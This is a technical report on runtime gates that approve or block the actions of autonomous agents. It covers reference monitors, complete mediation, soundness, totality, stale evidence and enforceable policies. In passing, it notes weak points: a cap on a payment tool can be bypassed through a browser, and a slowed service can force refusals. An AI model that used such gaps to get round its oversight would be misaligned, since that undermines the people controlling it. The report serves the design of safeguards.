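# Soundness and totality of runtime safeguards that accept or reject an autonomous system's actions

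## What a gate decides and how its guarantees are defined

A runtime safeguard is a program that accepts or rejects the actions an autonomous system proposes, such as sending an email or moving money. An action takes effect only if the safeguard accepts it. Engineers call such programs guardrails, shields, interceptors or execution monitors; this report uses the term gate. The idea comes from work on operating-system security in the early 1970s. Much recent work puts gates around language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call and with what data.

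If a gate is correct and no action bypasses it, it prevents forbidden actions whatever the system behind it proposes, so nobody has to trust that system. "Correct" covers several properties here, and a gate can have some of them without the others.

For example, a payment assistant pays its user's bills under the rule that no recipient may receive more than 500 in a day. This example adapts one from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint that has had little outside scrutiny; the cap and the amounts below are illustrative. In one day the assistant proposes four payments to the same recipient.

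| Proposed payment | Total if accepted | Verdict | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | accept | 200 |
| 250 | 450 | accept | 450 |
| 100 | 550 | refuse | 450 |
| 50 | 500 | accept | 500 |

The last row is easy to get wrong because the gate must count only money that has left the account, not money the assistant merely proposed to send. A gate that counted proposals would have a total of 550 after the third row and 600 after the fourth, so it would refuse a payment that breaks no rule.

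### The reference monitor

A gate has to be in the right place before the quality of its verdicts matters. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write programs on the machine. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be laid out as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the authorised operations in the cells.

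Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, it must run on every reference, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The second requirement matters because if the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small. The third exists because the security of the whole system rests on this one component, so someone has to be able to establish that it works in every case. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equated "small enough" with being capable of proof. Attacking the system was no substitute for proof. Anderson remarked that no known team had yet failed to break in, but a failed attack would still leave the state of the system unknown, since attacks can only reveal flaws.

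A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, shows how the requirements work as a test. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the supervisor to read from or write to a device, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always run. The supervisor itself did not qualify as a monitor either. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and successful penetration exercises had already shown that it was not tamper-proof.

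The second requirement, now usually called complete mediation, is that no action can take effect without passing through the gate. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and insisted that it cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. For example, a cap on the payment tool does not limit what the assistant can spend if the assistant can also log in to the bank through a browser.

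Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed in the meantime. The preprint *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) opens with the same concern. In its example, an agent helping a user named Oma renew her passport checks a draft and records that it can be submitted. Oma then changes one of the mandatory entries. The record is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one.

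Even a perfect reference monitor relies on assumptions. Anderson assumed that the system had identified its users correctly, that the hardware worked, and that other measures protected the premises and the communication lines. Assumptions like these make up the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the payment gate, the trusted base includes the clock that determines which day a payment belongs to.

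### Actions, traces and policies

Ray defines an action as a type of operation together with its data, such as a transfer with a recipient and an amount. The trace is the sequence of actions that have taken effect so far. When the gate blocks a proposed action, a "no-op" with no external effect replaces it, so the refused transfer of 100 leaves the trace unchanged.

A policy states which actions, or which sequences of actions, the system may perform. Ray represents it as a set *P* of infinite sequences, because a system that keeps running has no natural last action. For the payment assistant, *P* contains every sequence in which the transfers to each recipient on each day add up to at most 500. When the assistant proposes to send an amount *v* to recipient *k* on day *w*, the gate therefore has to test whether

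spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ 500,

where spent(*k*, *w*) is the sum of the transfers to *k* already in the trace for that day.

Policies of this kind are safety properties, meaning that every violation shows up in some finite trace that no later action can repair. Formally, for every sequence *x* outside *P* there is a number *n* such that any sequence beginning with the first *n* actions of *x* also lies outside *P*. Those first *n* actions form a bad prefix. The payments 200, 250 and 100 to one recipient on one day are a bad prefix for the cap, because no later transfer by the assistant reduces the day's total. The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because no finite trace rules out a later confirmation. With a safety property, the gate has a definite moment to act, when the next action would complete a bad prefix.

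Alglave and Cousot let permission depend on the current state of the world as well as the trace. That state can change without anything entering the trace. Their gate can suppress only the events that the system controls, so it cannot suppress Oma's edits. The payment assistant's gate has the same limit. If the user makes a transfer by hand in the bank's own app, the gate cannot stop it, and someone has to decide whether that transfer counts towards the 500.

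### Soundness and completeness need a standard

An acceptance can rest on a check of the policy itself or on a check of something that stands in for it. Alglave and Cousot call the stand-in an acceptance certificate. A certificate of acceptance is the finite evidence, or the list of conditions that evidence must establish, on which an acceptance rests. Theirs has five parts:

- the events and the state of the world have a defined meaning under the specification, and whatever the proposed event asserts is reliable;
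- a reliable message backs every claim that the specification requires at that point;
- the evidence is current;
- the necessary authority is on record;
- the resulting change to the world follows from the request and is one that the specification allows.

A gate is accept-sound when every action it accepts meets the stated conditions for acceptance.

Alglave and Cousot treat whether those conditions are the right ones as a separate property, acceptance adequacy, which holds when anything that passes the certificate complies with the policy. Suppose the payment gate's certificate is "the total in the ledger plus the new amount is at most 500", and the ledger runs an hour behind. The gate can apply this test correctly every time, which makes it accept-sound with respect to the certificate, and still let a total of 600 through because the certificate is inadequate.

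A gate is reject-sound when every rejection names a condition that fails. For example, "the day's total would be 550" is a sound reason for refusing the third payment. Rejecting that payment because "the recipient is not in the address book" would be unsound if the recipient is in it, even though the gate was right to refuse. If several conditions fail at once, Alglave and Cousot require the gate to report only one of them.

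A gate is complete when it accepts every action that meets the stated standard, so its completeness can depend on whether that standard is the certificate or the policy. If the certificate also requires the recipient to be in the address book, a payment of 50 to a new recipient complies with the policy but fails the certificate. A gate that refuses this payment can be complete with respect to the certificate but is incomplete with respect to the policy. Alglave and Cousot find such a gap in their own passport example, where the event policy permits a request to mark the old draft ready but the certificate rules it out because the current draft is a different one. An exact gate is both sound and complete with respect to the same standard. The gate in the table is exact with respect to the cap, provided its running total is right.

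Transparency is completeness over a whole run, meaning that the gate never blocks or alters anything a policy-obeying system does. A gate can be transparent without being complete on every action. For example, a gate might freeze a recipient for the rest of the day after refusing one payment. It would accept payments of 200 and 250, refuse 100, and then refuse 50 as well. It is not complete, because the payment of 50 complied with the policy, but it is still transparent, because a system that never proposes a forbidden payment never triggers the freeze. This cannot happen in Ray's model, where the gate decides from the actions that took effect and keeps no record of refused ones, but it can happen in real software, which often keeps such a record.

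### Gates that have some of the properties

A gate with one good property is easy to write. The table compares three useless gates and one impractical one with the gate that keeps a running total. Each gate is judged against the policy itself, except that the proof-searching gate is complete only for actions whose compliance has a proof.

| Gate | Accept-sound | Reject-sound | Complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
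| Refuses everything | yes | no | no | yes |
| Accepts everything | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Never answers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Accepts on finding a proof of compliance, otherwise searches on | yes | yes | for provable cases | no |
| Keeps a correct running total | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A total gate returns a verdict on every input it can be given. A gate that refuses everything is total and never accepts a forbidden action, so the claim that a gate "lets nothing bad through" carries little information by itself. Statistical guarantees have the same weakness. For gates that rely on a fallible judge, Ray derives a certificate that limits the rate of misses (acceptances of actions that violate the policy), but notes that a rule that blocks everything may be the only one that meets it. Refusing everything also does harm, because it blocks authorised use. Saltzer and Schroeder counted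 denial of use, in which an intruder keeps authorised people from their own information, as a security violation alongside theft and tampering.

A silent gate gives no verdicts, so it is worthless, yet it is both accept-sound and reject-sound because it makes no false acceptances and reports no false reasons. Both kinds of soundness constrain only the verdicts a gate gives, while totality requires the gate to give a verdict in every case. It follows from the gate's contract, by a short argument, that a gate that is total and sound on both sides must get every case of the certificate right.

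### Three senses of totality

In its weakest sense, totality means that a verdict is defined for every input. Much real software lacks even this property. A payment gate whose rules cover only positive amounts in one currency has no verdict for a transfer of −100, or for one with the currency missing. Alglave and Cousot use totality in this sense, where every properly formed call returns an acceptance or a rejection with a reason. They add that their theorem about such a gate does not prove that one can be built.

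A stronger sense of totality requires that the computation always end, because a rule can define a verdict for every input even when no program can compute all those verdicts. For example, the rule "accept a program if and only if it eventually stops" assigns a verdict to every program, but no procedure that always ends can compute all those verdicts.

A still stronger requirement is that the computation end before a deadline. A proof search that is certain to finish within a year is total in the second sense, but it is too slow for approving a bill payment. The payment cap easily meets this requirement, since each verdict takes one lookup, one addition and one comparison.

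Designers can achieve the strongest sense of totality by starting a clock for each proposal and having the gate refuse if it fails with an error or reaches no verdict before time runs out. As long as the clock and the refusal work, every proposal gets an answer in time. This adds no new acceptances, so an accept-sound gate stays accept-sound, but it reduces completeness. If the gate consults a fraud-checking service that takes three seconds and the deadline is two, the gate refuses the payment of 50 even though the day's total would have been exactly 500. Anyone who can slow that service down can therefore block payments.

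Reporting a timeout as a violation also weakens a gate's reject-soundness. Alglave and Cousot class the refusal of an unresolved case as a conservative decision, and count it as a sound rejection only when the reported reason establishes that a check failed. When a check times out, the gate can accurately report "No verdict within two seconds", but not "Cap exceeded".

Before either preprint, Saltzer and Schroeder argued for "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which users soon notice, whereas a mistake in one that looks for reasons to exclude tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Ray's model also supports refusing by default, because in the model blocking an action never adds a bad prefix to the trace. But the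 model leaves out delays, retries and other side effects of a block, and some systems, such as a car at speed, cannot safely do nothing.

### Decidable and confirmable questions

How much completeness a gate loses to a deadline depends on the question it has to decide. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always stops with the correct answer. Whether a name is on a printed guest list is decidable, because reading to the end of the list settles it. Whether 450 plus 100 exceeds 500 is also decidable.

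A question is confirmable (technically, computably enumerable) when a search eventually confirms every "yes" case and never confirms a "no" case, though it may run forever on a "no" case. For example, someone waiting at a bus stop without a timetable can confirm that a bus is coming once it arrives, but can't conclude that none will ever come, however long they wait.

We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. Running it cannot confirm that it never halts, because however long it has run, it might stop at the next step. Studying the program's text can sometimes settle the question, as with a loop that has no exit. But no method can confirm every case in which a program runs forever, for a reason that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose such a method existed and we ran it alongside the program in question. Eventually either the program would stop or the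 method would confirm that it never will, so the two together would decide halting for every program. We could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program, uses this combined procedure to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping if it halts and halting if it does not. Given its own text, *D* would halt exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no such method exists.

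If the condition for acceptance is that a program halts, a gate can run the program in isolation and accept it once it stops. This gate is accept-sound and complete, but it never returns a decision on programs that run forever. Adding a deadline makes it total, but it then rejects slow programs that would have halted. If the condition is instead that a program runs forever, as one might want of a server, no gate is both accept-sound and complete, even with unlimited time.

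## The contract of a sound and total safeguard

An agent's action often has to meet several conditions at once, rather than a single one such as "the program halts" or "the day's total is at most 500". Before an app marks a passport application as ready, for example, the form must be complete, the applicant must have agreed, and the evidence for both must still apply to the current draft. Alglave and Cousot wrote a contract for gates that check such combinations of conditions, which covers acceptances, rejections and the assumptions behind both.

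In this model, a gate receives five inputs: the trace, the current state of the world, the proposed event, the state that would follow it, and the context (the messages selected for the component that proposed the event). The event is a record containing the component's message, the change it requests in the world, the earlier events it cites as evidence, and any permissions. The gate accepts or rejects the event, and a rejection must include a failed check and a reason.

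### The five checks

The five parts of the acceptance certificate work as separate checks, and an event must pass all of them.

The validity check requires the specification to assign a meaning to the current state of the world, every event in the trace and the proposed event. The event's message must assert at least one claim, unless it is a message reserved for events that claim nothing, and every claim it asserts must be reliable.

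A claim is reliable only if three bodies of knowledge each support their part of it: the messages in the context, the facts extracted from the selected sources, and the accepted facts and rules of the domain, such as the real requirements for renewing a passport. A body of knowledge supports a statement if the statement follows from it and the statement's negation does not. Alglave and Cousot check the statement and its negation separately, so a statement can also be refuted (only its negation follows), contradictory (both follow) or unknown (neither follows). In any of these three cases, a claim that depends on the statement is unreliable.

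The source must also support the exact claim in the message. The passport app in the preprint stores the same thumbnail for a sharp scan and a blurred one, so the thumbnail alone does not support the claim that the passport's digits are readable.

The required-claims check covers the claims that the specification requires at this point in the run, whether or not the proposed message mentions them. A reliable message must support each claim. The witness check then requires current evidence in the trace.

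The authority check passes if each permission that the specification requires occurs in the trace or in the authority field of an earlier event. Revoking a permission does not delete it from the trace, so if the specification always required the same permission, the check would still pass after a revocation. The specification therefore has to handle revocation another way. For the passport app, Alglave and Cousot treat a revoked confirmation as stale evidence.

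The actuation check accepts a change to the world only if the proposed next state is the one the recorded request produces and the specification permits that request in the current state.

### Stale evidence

An earlier event is a witness for a claim if the proposed event cites it and its recorded meaning includes the claim. Write *W*(*i*, *c*) when event *i* in the trace is a witness for claim *c*, and *Inv*(*j*, *i*, *c*) when event *j* invalidates event *i* as evidence for *c*. The evidence for *c* is stale when two conditions hold:

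- for some *i* < *j*, both *W*(*i*, *c*) and *Inv*(*j*, *i*, *c*) are true;
- no witness for *c* is current, which means that every one has a later event that invalidates it.

The second condition allows new evidence to replace old evidence. Suppose the payment assistant checks at 9:00 that the balance covers a bill, another payment leaves the account at 9:30, and the assistant repeats the check at 9:35. The 9:30 payment invalidates the 9:00 check, but the 9:35 check is a current witness for the same claim, so the gate has no stale evidence to report.

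The witness check also fails if a citation refers to an event that is not in the trace or if a claim that needs evidence has none. Every claim recorded in a cited event needs a current witness, even if the action did not depend on that claim. An agent can therefore fail the check simply because it cited outdated evidence that its action did not need.

In this model, only an event in the trace can make evidence stale, so the old check still counts as current after an edit that no service has recorded. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a protocol for compliance decisions, also sets a maximum age for each item of evidence based on its source and the risk of the action, and certain events shorten that age. This limit bounds how long an unrecorded change can go unnoticed, but it also means refusing some old evidence that is still good. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, records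 the strength of evidence separately from its freshness, so a fact can be both proven and stale. It refuses any query that depends on a stale fact and lists the sources that have changed.

### Delay between the verdict and the action

Alglave and Cousot's model treats an accepted event and its effect as one step, so nothing can change between them, but real software has to ensure this. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) requires the check and the write to form one atomic step, which nothing else can interrupt, because a check made before a write can miss a change that happens in between. It also distinguishes withdrawn permissions from changed data. A dispatcher that checked only for withdrawn permissions passed every cancellation test and failed every test in which the data changed at the same time.

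Slow checks add to the problem because evidence can expire while the gate waits for them to finish. In an example from *Before Agents Act* (2026), an observation made at time zero is valid until 8 seconds, and the action takes 1 second. A scheduler that accounted only for the observation would plan the action for 1.2 seconds. But the last mandatory check finishes at 10 seconds, and preparing the results takes another 0.2, so the action cannot start until 10.2 seconds, after the observation has expired.

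*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approved actions later become inadmissible. It retested each approved action in five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and a job dispatcher, against the state recorded eight control steps later. Of the actions that were admissible when approved, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become inadmissible, depending on the system. The systems' ordinary operation invalidated these approvals without any attacker.

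A filter added later estimates how long an approval will last by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change. For example, if packet loss is 6%, the limit is 10% and the loss has been changing by one percentage point per step, the estimate is four steps. The filter would then refuse an approval that takes eight steps to use and substitute a fallback action. With the filter, expiry rates fell to between 0 and 1.8%.

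A sudden jump can exceed the estimate, so the estimate is not a guarantee. The filter might also lower the expiry rate partly by blocking more actions, but when Shraga and colleagues examined this in the sensor network, it removed every expired approval without changing the average reward. In this experiment, a fixed rule made the approvals instead of the language model the design is meant for, so the figures measure the effect of delay separately from errors of judgement.

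### What an acceptance guarantees

Theorem 10.2 of Alglave and Cousot's preprint gives three premises under which every accepted step is permitted. The failures in the table are illustrative.

| Premise | Who has to establish it | How it could fail for a payment gate |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance soundness: every event the gate accepts passes the five checks | The gate's developers | The gate adds up the day's payments wrongly |
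| Acceptance adequacy: the policy permits every event that passes the five checks | The people who write the specification and the policy | The specification omits the daily cap |
| Faithful records: each event record matches what the component did | The developers of the components and of the orchestrator, the software that runs them and records their results | The record shows a transfer of 50, but the bank tool sent 500 |

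Suppose the orchestrator carries out a step that the gate accepted. The event passed the five checks by acceptance soundness, so the policy permits it by adequacy. Because the record is faithful, the permitted event is also the one that happened.

Applying the argument to each accepted step in turn extends it to a whole run. Steps by the user or the environment cannot break the guarantee, because the policy restricts only what the system does.

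Each step of this proof is simple, so the theorem's value depends on how well people can establish its premises. In the passport example, adequacy needs no separate argument, because the policy requires only current witnesses for marking a draft ready and the certificate already includes that check. A policy written by someone else, such as a government's renewal rules, would need an argument that the five checks are enough.

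*Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) contains a similar theorem, in which a permit implies that each obligation has valid evidence. It has to assume that the evidence is sound to conclude that the required conditions hold in the world, and it notes that such assumptions "cannot be derived from a certificate signature". A signature can show who issued a certificate and that nobody has altered it, but the evidence inside may still be wrong. Fresh evidence can also be wrong, as *Before Agents Act* acknowledges. For example, a broken sensor can produce a recent but incorrect reading.

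### Rejection with a reason

Each check can fail only in certain ways, and these are the reasons that a gate can report.

| Failed check | Possible reasons |
|---|---|
| Validity | A state or event has no defined meaning; the message has no defined meaning or asserts nothing; a claim in it is unreliable; the orchestrator could not have selected this context |
| Required claims | No reliable message backs a required claim; the orchestrator could not have selected this context |
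| Witnesses | A citation leads nowhere; evidence is missing; evidence is stale |
| Authority | A required permission is absent |
| Actuation | The next state is not what the request produces; the specification forbids the request |

Alglave and Cousot prove that a check fails exactly when at least one of its reasons holds. Every failure therefore has a true reason, though a gate may not be able to find it. The result also implies that a reject-sound gate rejects only when the certificate fails. If the reported reason is true, the named check fails, and an event that fails any check does not meet the certificate.

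### Why a sound and total gate decides the certificate

Theorem 10.6 combines the requirements on acceptances and rejections with totality. Let *x* be a call to the gate whose context matches the one in the event record, and let *C*(*x*) mean that the certificate holds for that call. The theorem assumes that:

- if the gate accepts *x*, then *C*(*x*) is true (acceptance soundness);
- if the gate rejects *x*, then *C*(*x*) is false (this follows from rejection soundness, as just shown);
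- the gate either accepts *x* or rejects it with a reason (totality).

Suppose *C*(*x*) is true. By totality, the gate accepts or rejects. A rejection would make *C*(*x*) false, which is a contradiction, so the gate accepts. Now suppose *C*(*x*) is false. An acceptance would make it true, so the gate must reject. Therefore

the gate accepts *x* ⇔ *C*(*x*) is true,

the gate rejects *x* ⇔ *C*(*x*) is false.

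All three assumptions are necessary. A gate that refuses everything, one that accepts everything and one that never answers each fail a different assumption while satisfying the other two, and none of them decides the certificate.

By the theorem, an accept-sound gate that refuses a few good actions to be safe must sometimes give a false reason or no verdict.

This is completeness with respect to the certificate, but not necessarily with respect to the policy, because adequacy requires only that the certificate imply the policy. Alglave and Cousot's Theorem 11.2 shows that, under the same assumptions, the gate lets through every permitted action exactly when the policy also implies the certificate.

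Theorem 10.6 assumes a gate with all three properties but does not show that anyone can build one. It also implies that if no program can decide a certificate, every program used as a gate for it lacks at least one of acceptance soundness, rejection soundness and totality. Alglave and Cousot's certificate could easily be undecidable in practice, because it refers to the accepted knowledge of the domain, which the running system may not have.

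### Unresolved cases

Suppose a payment gate must confirm that a recipient is still approved, but the server that holds the list is down. Withholding the payment is prudent, but the contract has no verdict for "could not tell". If the gate reports "recipient not approved", it is no longer reject-sound, because that reason may be false. Reporting "unresolved" would be accurate, but the gate would no longer be total as the theorem defines it, because only acceptances and rejections that name a failed check count as verdicts.

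In both cases, the gate may be refusing an action that meets the certificate. Its acceptances are as trustworthy as before, because Theorem 10.2 does not require rejection soundness or totality.

Practical designs often define a separate outcome for unresolved cases. When a source is unavailable, *Provable Compliance* allows stronger verification, review, a hold, a "Stale/Unknown" label or refusal, but it does not allow the system to assume that an earlier result still holds. In *Cognitive Admission Control*, an unresolved obligation blocks the permit, and the theorem's guarantee applies only to permits.

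The distinction is useful to whoever receives the verdict. "Approval withdrawn" means the user needs a new approval, whereas "server unavailable" means the assistant should try again later.

### Accepting with incomplete knowledge

A gate can sometimes accept safely without exact knowledge of the domain. Alglave and Cousot let the designers supply a lower bound and an upper bound on the true knowledge base. Everything that follows from the lower bound also follows from the true knowledge base, and everything that follows from the true knowledge base also follows from the upper bound. The gate treats a claim as supported if the claim follows from the lower bound and its negation does not follow from the upper bound. The claim must then follow from the true knowledge base as well, and its negation must not.

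Suppose a company's gate may allow payments only to approved suppliers. The lower bound contains signed contracts and confirmed terminations. The upper bound adds pending contracts and unconfirmed reports of terminations.

| Supplier's records | "Approved" follows from lower bound | "Approved" follows from upper bound | "Not approved" follows from upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | yes | yes | no | supported |
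| Signed contract and an unconfirmed report that it has ended | yes | yes | yes | unresolved |
| Pending contract | no | yes | no | unresolved |
| None | no | no | no | not supported |

In the second row, the upper bound implies both "approved" and "not approved". This contradiction is harmless because the framework tracks a claim and its negation separately.

If the certificate holds under this stricter test, it holds for every knowledge base that lies between the bounds and fits the rules the system applies to its sources. The designers must show that at least one such knowledge base exists, because the guarantee would cover no cases if none existed. They must also keep fixed the other inputs, such as the context and the source facts.

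A failed test gives the gate no basis for accepting, but it does not by itself justify a rejection. The two unresolved suppliers may turn out to be approved. For the supplier with no records, however, "approved" does not follow even from the upper bound, so no knowledge base between the bounds can support the claim. The gate can therefore soundly reject the payment.

### The passport example

Alglave and Cousot apply the whole contract to a small version of Oma's passport renewal. The app has four pieces of evidence about her draft, *d*₀: she chose the UK renewal route, a picture check passed, a form check passed, and she confirmed the draft. The app proposes to mark *d*₀ as ready and cites all four. No later event has invalidated any of them, Oma's confirmation supplies the authority, and the request changes the state of *d*₀ from "not ready" to "ready". All five checks pass, so the gate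 accepts the request.

Oma then edits the form. The current draft is now *d*₁, which is not ready. At first nothing records the edit, but soon a service detects it and adds an event to the trace that invalidates the old form check. When the app proposes to mark *d*₁ as ready and cites the same four events, the gate rejects the proposal because the evidence that the form is complete is now stale.

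The proposal fails every check except actuation, so the gate could have given other true reasons for rejecting it. Neither the sources nor the domain knowledge supports the claim that *d*₁ is ready, none of the cited events is evidence about *d*₁'s picture or form, and Oma has not confirmed the new draft. The contract requires only one reason, so an app that fixed just the reported problem might be rejected several more times. To succeed, it needs a new picture check, a new form check and a new confirmation. The domain knowledge already includes the fact that the new picture is acceptable, but the gate still counts the evidence as missing because the proposal cites no event that recorded it.

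The example also includes a neural component that can return either of two messages from the same context, before any edit: "*d*₀ is ready" or "*d*₁ is ready". The gate accepts the supported message about *d*₀ and rejects the one about *d*₁. Alglave and Cousot deliberately gave the context a faulty rule that ignores which draft a check was about, so the context does imply that *d*₁ is ready. The gate still rejects that message because a claim must also have support from the sources and the domain knowledge. They checked the example's verdicts by machine but did not run it with a live model, so it illustrates the contract but does not measure how often a real gate would err.

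In another branch of the example, Oma edits the form before the app proposes to mark *d*₀ as ready, and no service has recorded the edit. The trace is identical to the one in the accepted case. The gate still rejects the proposal on the actuation check, because the current draft is *d*₁. It can do this only because the model supplies the true state of the world as an input. A real gate has to get that state from a service, and here no service has reported the edit.

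### What the gate can observe

A gate has to give the same verdict in any two situations where its inputs are the same. Suppose the supplier rule now depends on a list of approved recipients that the company can change at any time, and the gate reads a copy saved at 8:00. At noon, the assistant proposes to pay Maple Plumbing, which is on the copy. The company may or may not have removed Maple Plumbing from the current list since 8:00, but the gate has to give the same verdict either way.

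| World | Copy from 8:00 | Current list | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Maple is on it | Maple is on it | accept |
| Changed | Maple is on it | The company removed Maple at 10:00 | refuse |

Accepting the payment sends money to a removed supplier in the changed world, while refusing it blocks a legitimate payment in the unchanged world. More computing power would not help, because the copy lacks the information needed to tell the two worlds apart.

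Alglave and Cousot's Theorem 11.3 describes the best that a gate can do here. Let *R* be a set of possible worlds that includes every world the system could really be in, and let obs(*w*) be what the gate observes in world *w*. The most permissive sound gate follows this rule:

accept observation *o* ⇔ every world *w* in *R* with obs(*w*) = *o* passes the certificate.

This gate is accept-sound because the real world is always one of the worlds it checks. No sound gate can accept more, because accepting an observation that also matches an unacceptable world would be a false acceptance whenever that world was the real one. The gate is exact only if no two worlds in *R* produce the same observation but require opposite verdicts. With the 8:00 copy, the rule rejects the payment to Maple.

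The guarantee depends on the set *R*. Adding worlds to *R* can only remove acceptances, so a designer who is unsure what is possible can safely include too many, but leaving out a real possibility is dangerous. If a designer assumed that nobody edits the list during the day, they would leave out the world in which the list changes, and the gate would accept a payment to Maple after Maple had been removed from the list.

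A rejection reason must hold in every world that matches the observation. "Maple is not approved" is false in the unchanged world, so a gate with only the 8:00 copy has no sound reason to reject. The gate is not accept-sound if it accepts, not reject-sound if it rejects, and not total if it does neither. In general, a gate that is total and sound on both sides exists exactly when every observation it must reject has a rejection reason that holds in all matching worlds (Theorem 11.4).

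This condition is stricter than exactness. Suppose a service returns "blocked" both when a supplier has lost its approval and when a required signature is missing. The gate should refuse in both cases, so it can get every verdict right. But the response doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the gate can give a sound reason only if that reason applies to both.

Maple's case could be solved by a live lookup of the list, or by a service that uses fewer resources and reports only which recipients the company has removed since 8:00. Similarly, the gate in the passport example needs the service that observes edits to distinguish the edited draft from the old one.

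A designer with many services available may want to use as few as possible. By Theorem 11.5, a sufficient set must include, for every pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable world, at least one service that gives different answers in the two. Testing a proposed set is easy because it only requires comparing the answers for each pair. Deciding whether some set of at most *k* services is sufficient is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

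The proof translates a known hard problem, Set Cover, into a choice of services. Set Cover is the problem of deciding, given a set of items and some collections of them, whether *k* of the collections together contain every item. Alglave and Cousot create one acceptable world for each item, one unacceptable world, and one service for each collection. Every service returns 0 in the unacceptable world. In an item's world, a service returns 1 if its collection contains that item and 0 otherwise. The chosen services separate every acceptable world from the unacceptable one exactly when their collections together contain every item. Choosing services is therefore hard even with yes-or-no services and a single unacceptable world.

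The hard part is finding a small set of services. A designer with only a few services can try every combination, or use them all, since adding a service never makes two distinguishable worlds look alike. But each extra service may take time to respond, and other evidence can expire during the wait.

### When a total gate can be computed

Section 11 of the preprint gives conditions under which a program can compute these verdicts. The set of possible worlds must be finite, and the program must have a list of them or a procedure that produces the whole list and stops. The program must also be able to decide whether the certificate holds in each world, compute what the gate would observe there, and tell whether two observations are equal. The program then groups the worlds by observation and accepts a group only if the certificate holds in every world in it.

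To give reasons as well, the program needs a finite list of candidate reasons for each world, including every reason that is true there, and a way to test whether a reason holds in a given world. For each rejected group, it picks one world and searches that world's list for a reason that holds in every world in the group. If one exists, it is on the list, so the search succeeds. With a live lookup, each of Maple's two worlds forms its own group. The program accepts the payment in the unchanged world and rejects it in the changed one, giving the reason that Maple is not approved.

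These conditions can fail when the domain's rules are rich enough to have infinitely many consequences. A claim has support only if it follows from the rules and its negation does not. If a program can list the facts and rules, and each rule has finitely many premises, the program can confirm that a claim follows by listing derivations until one ends in the claim. In general, no such search can confirm that the negation does not follow. A proof of the claim, supplied by the agent with its action, therefore leaves open whether the negation also follows.

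A finite knowledge base removes this obstacle, because a program can compute everything that follows from it. The other checks must still be decidable, and the gate's observations must still determine whether the certificate holds.

An upper bound can help when the true knowledge base is too complex. If a program can compute everything that follows from the upper bound, it can establish that a claim's negation follows from neither the upper bound nor the true knowledge base. Proving the claim from the lower bound then completes the test of support. Some claims with real support stay unresolved under this method, as could happen with the supplier whose contract has ended according to an unconfirmed report.

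## Which policies a gate can enforce over a whole run

A gate accepts or rejects one proposal at a time, but a policy such as the daily cap covers the whole run. For each decision, the gate has only the trace so far and no information about what the system will propose next. This is enough to enforce some policies, but for others every possible gate either lets a violation through or interferes with a system that would have complied, even with perfect information about the present.

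### Monitors that can only stop the program

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only terminate the program before a step that would violate the policy. He started from a very broad notion of policy, a test that a program passes or fails on the set of all its possible executions. Every policy that such a monitor can enforce meets three conditions:

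- The policy judges each execution separately, because the monitor sees only the one that is happening.
- If the policy rules out a finite execution, it also rules out every continuation. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
- If the policy rules out an execution, some finite part of that execution is already enough to rule it out, because the monitor has to act at a definite moment.

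Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different, which a single execution does not show. The rule "nobody waits forever for the printer" fails the third condition, because any finite wait could still end.

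Schneider specified safety properties with security automata, machines that change state as they read the program's steps. If the automaton has no transition for the next step, the monitor terminates the program. One of his examples prohibits sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every step, and reading a file moves it to a state with no transition for sending. The guarantee again depends on complete mediation, and Schneider warned that some of the steps that send a message may be deep inside the program.

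Two monitors of this kind running together enforce both of their policies, so a designer can write a small automaton for each rule.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, but it cannot enforce every safety property. The rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation is visible as soon as the time runs out. A monitor cannot enforce it, however, because terminating the program does not stop time from passing. If the rule instead sets the limit in program steps, the monitor can enforce it by terminating the program before the step that would exceed the limit.

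### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) explains that this monitor can hold actions back until the sequence so far complies with the policy, and then release them.

Suppose the rule is that a confirmation from the assistant to its user eventually follows every payment. The assistant proposes to pay the rent and then the gas bill, and the monitor holds both payments. When the assistant proposes a confirmation, the monitor releases all three actions in their original order. If the confirmation never comes, neither payment reaches the bank. A compliant assistant's actions all eventually take effect, but later than it proposed them.

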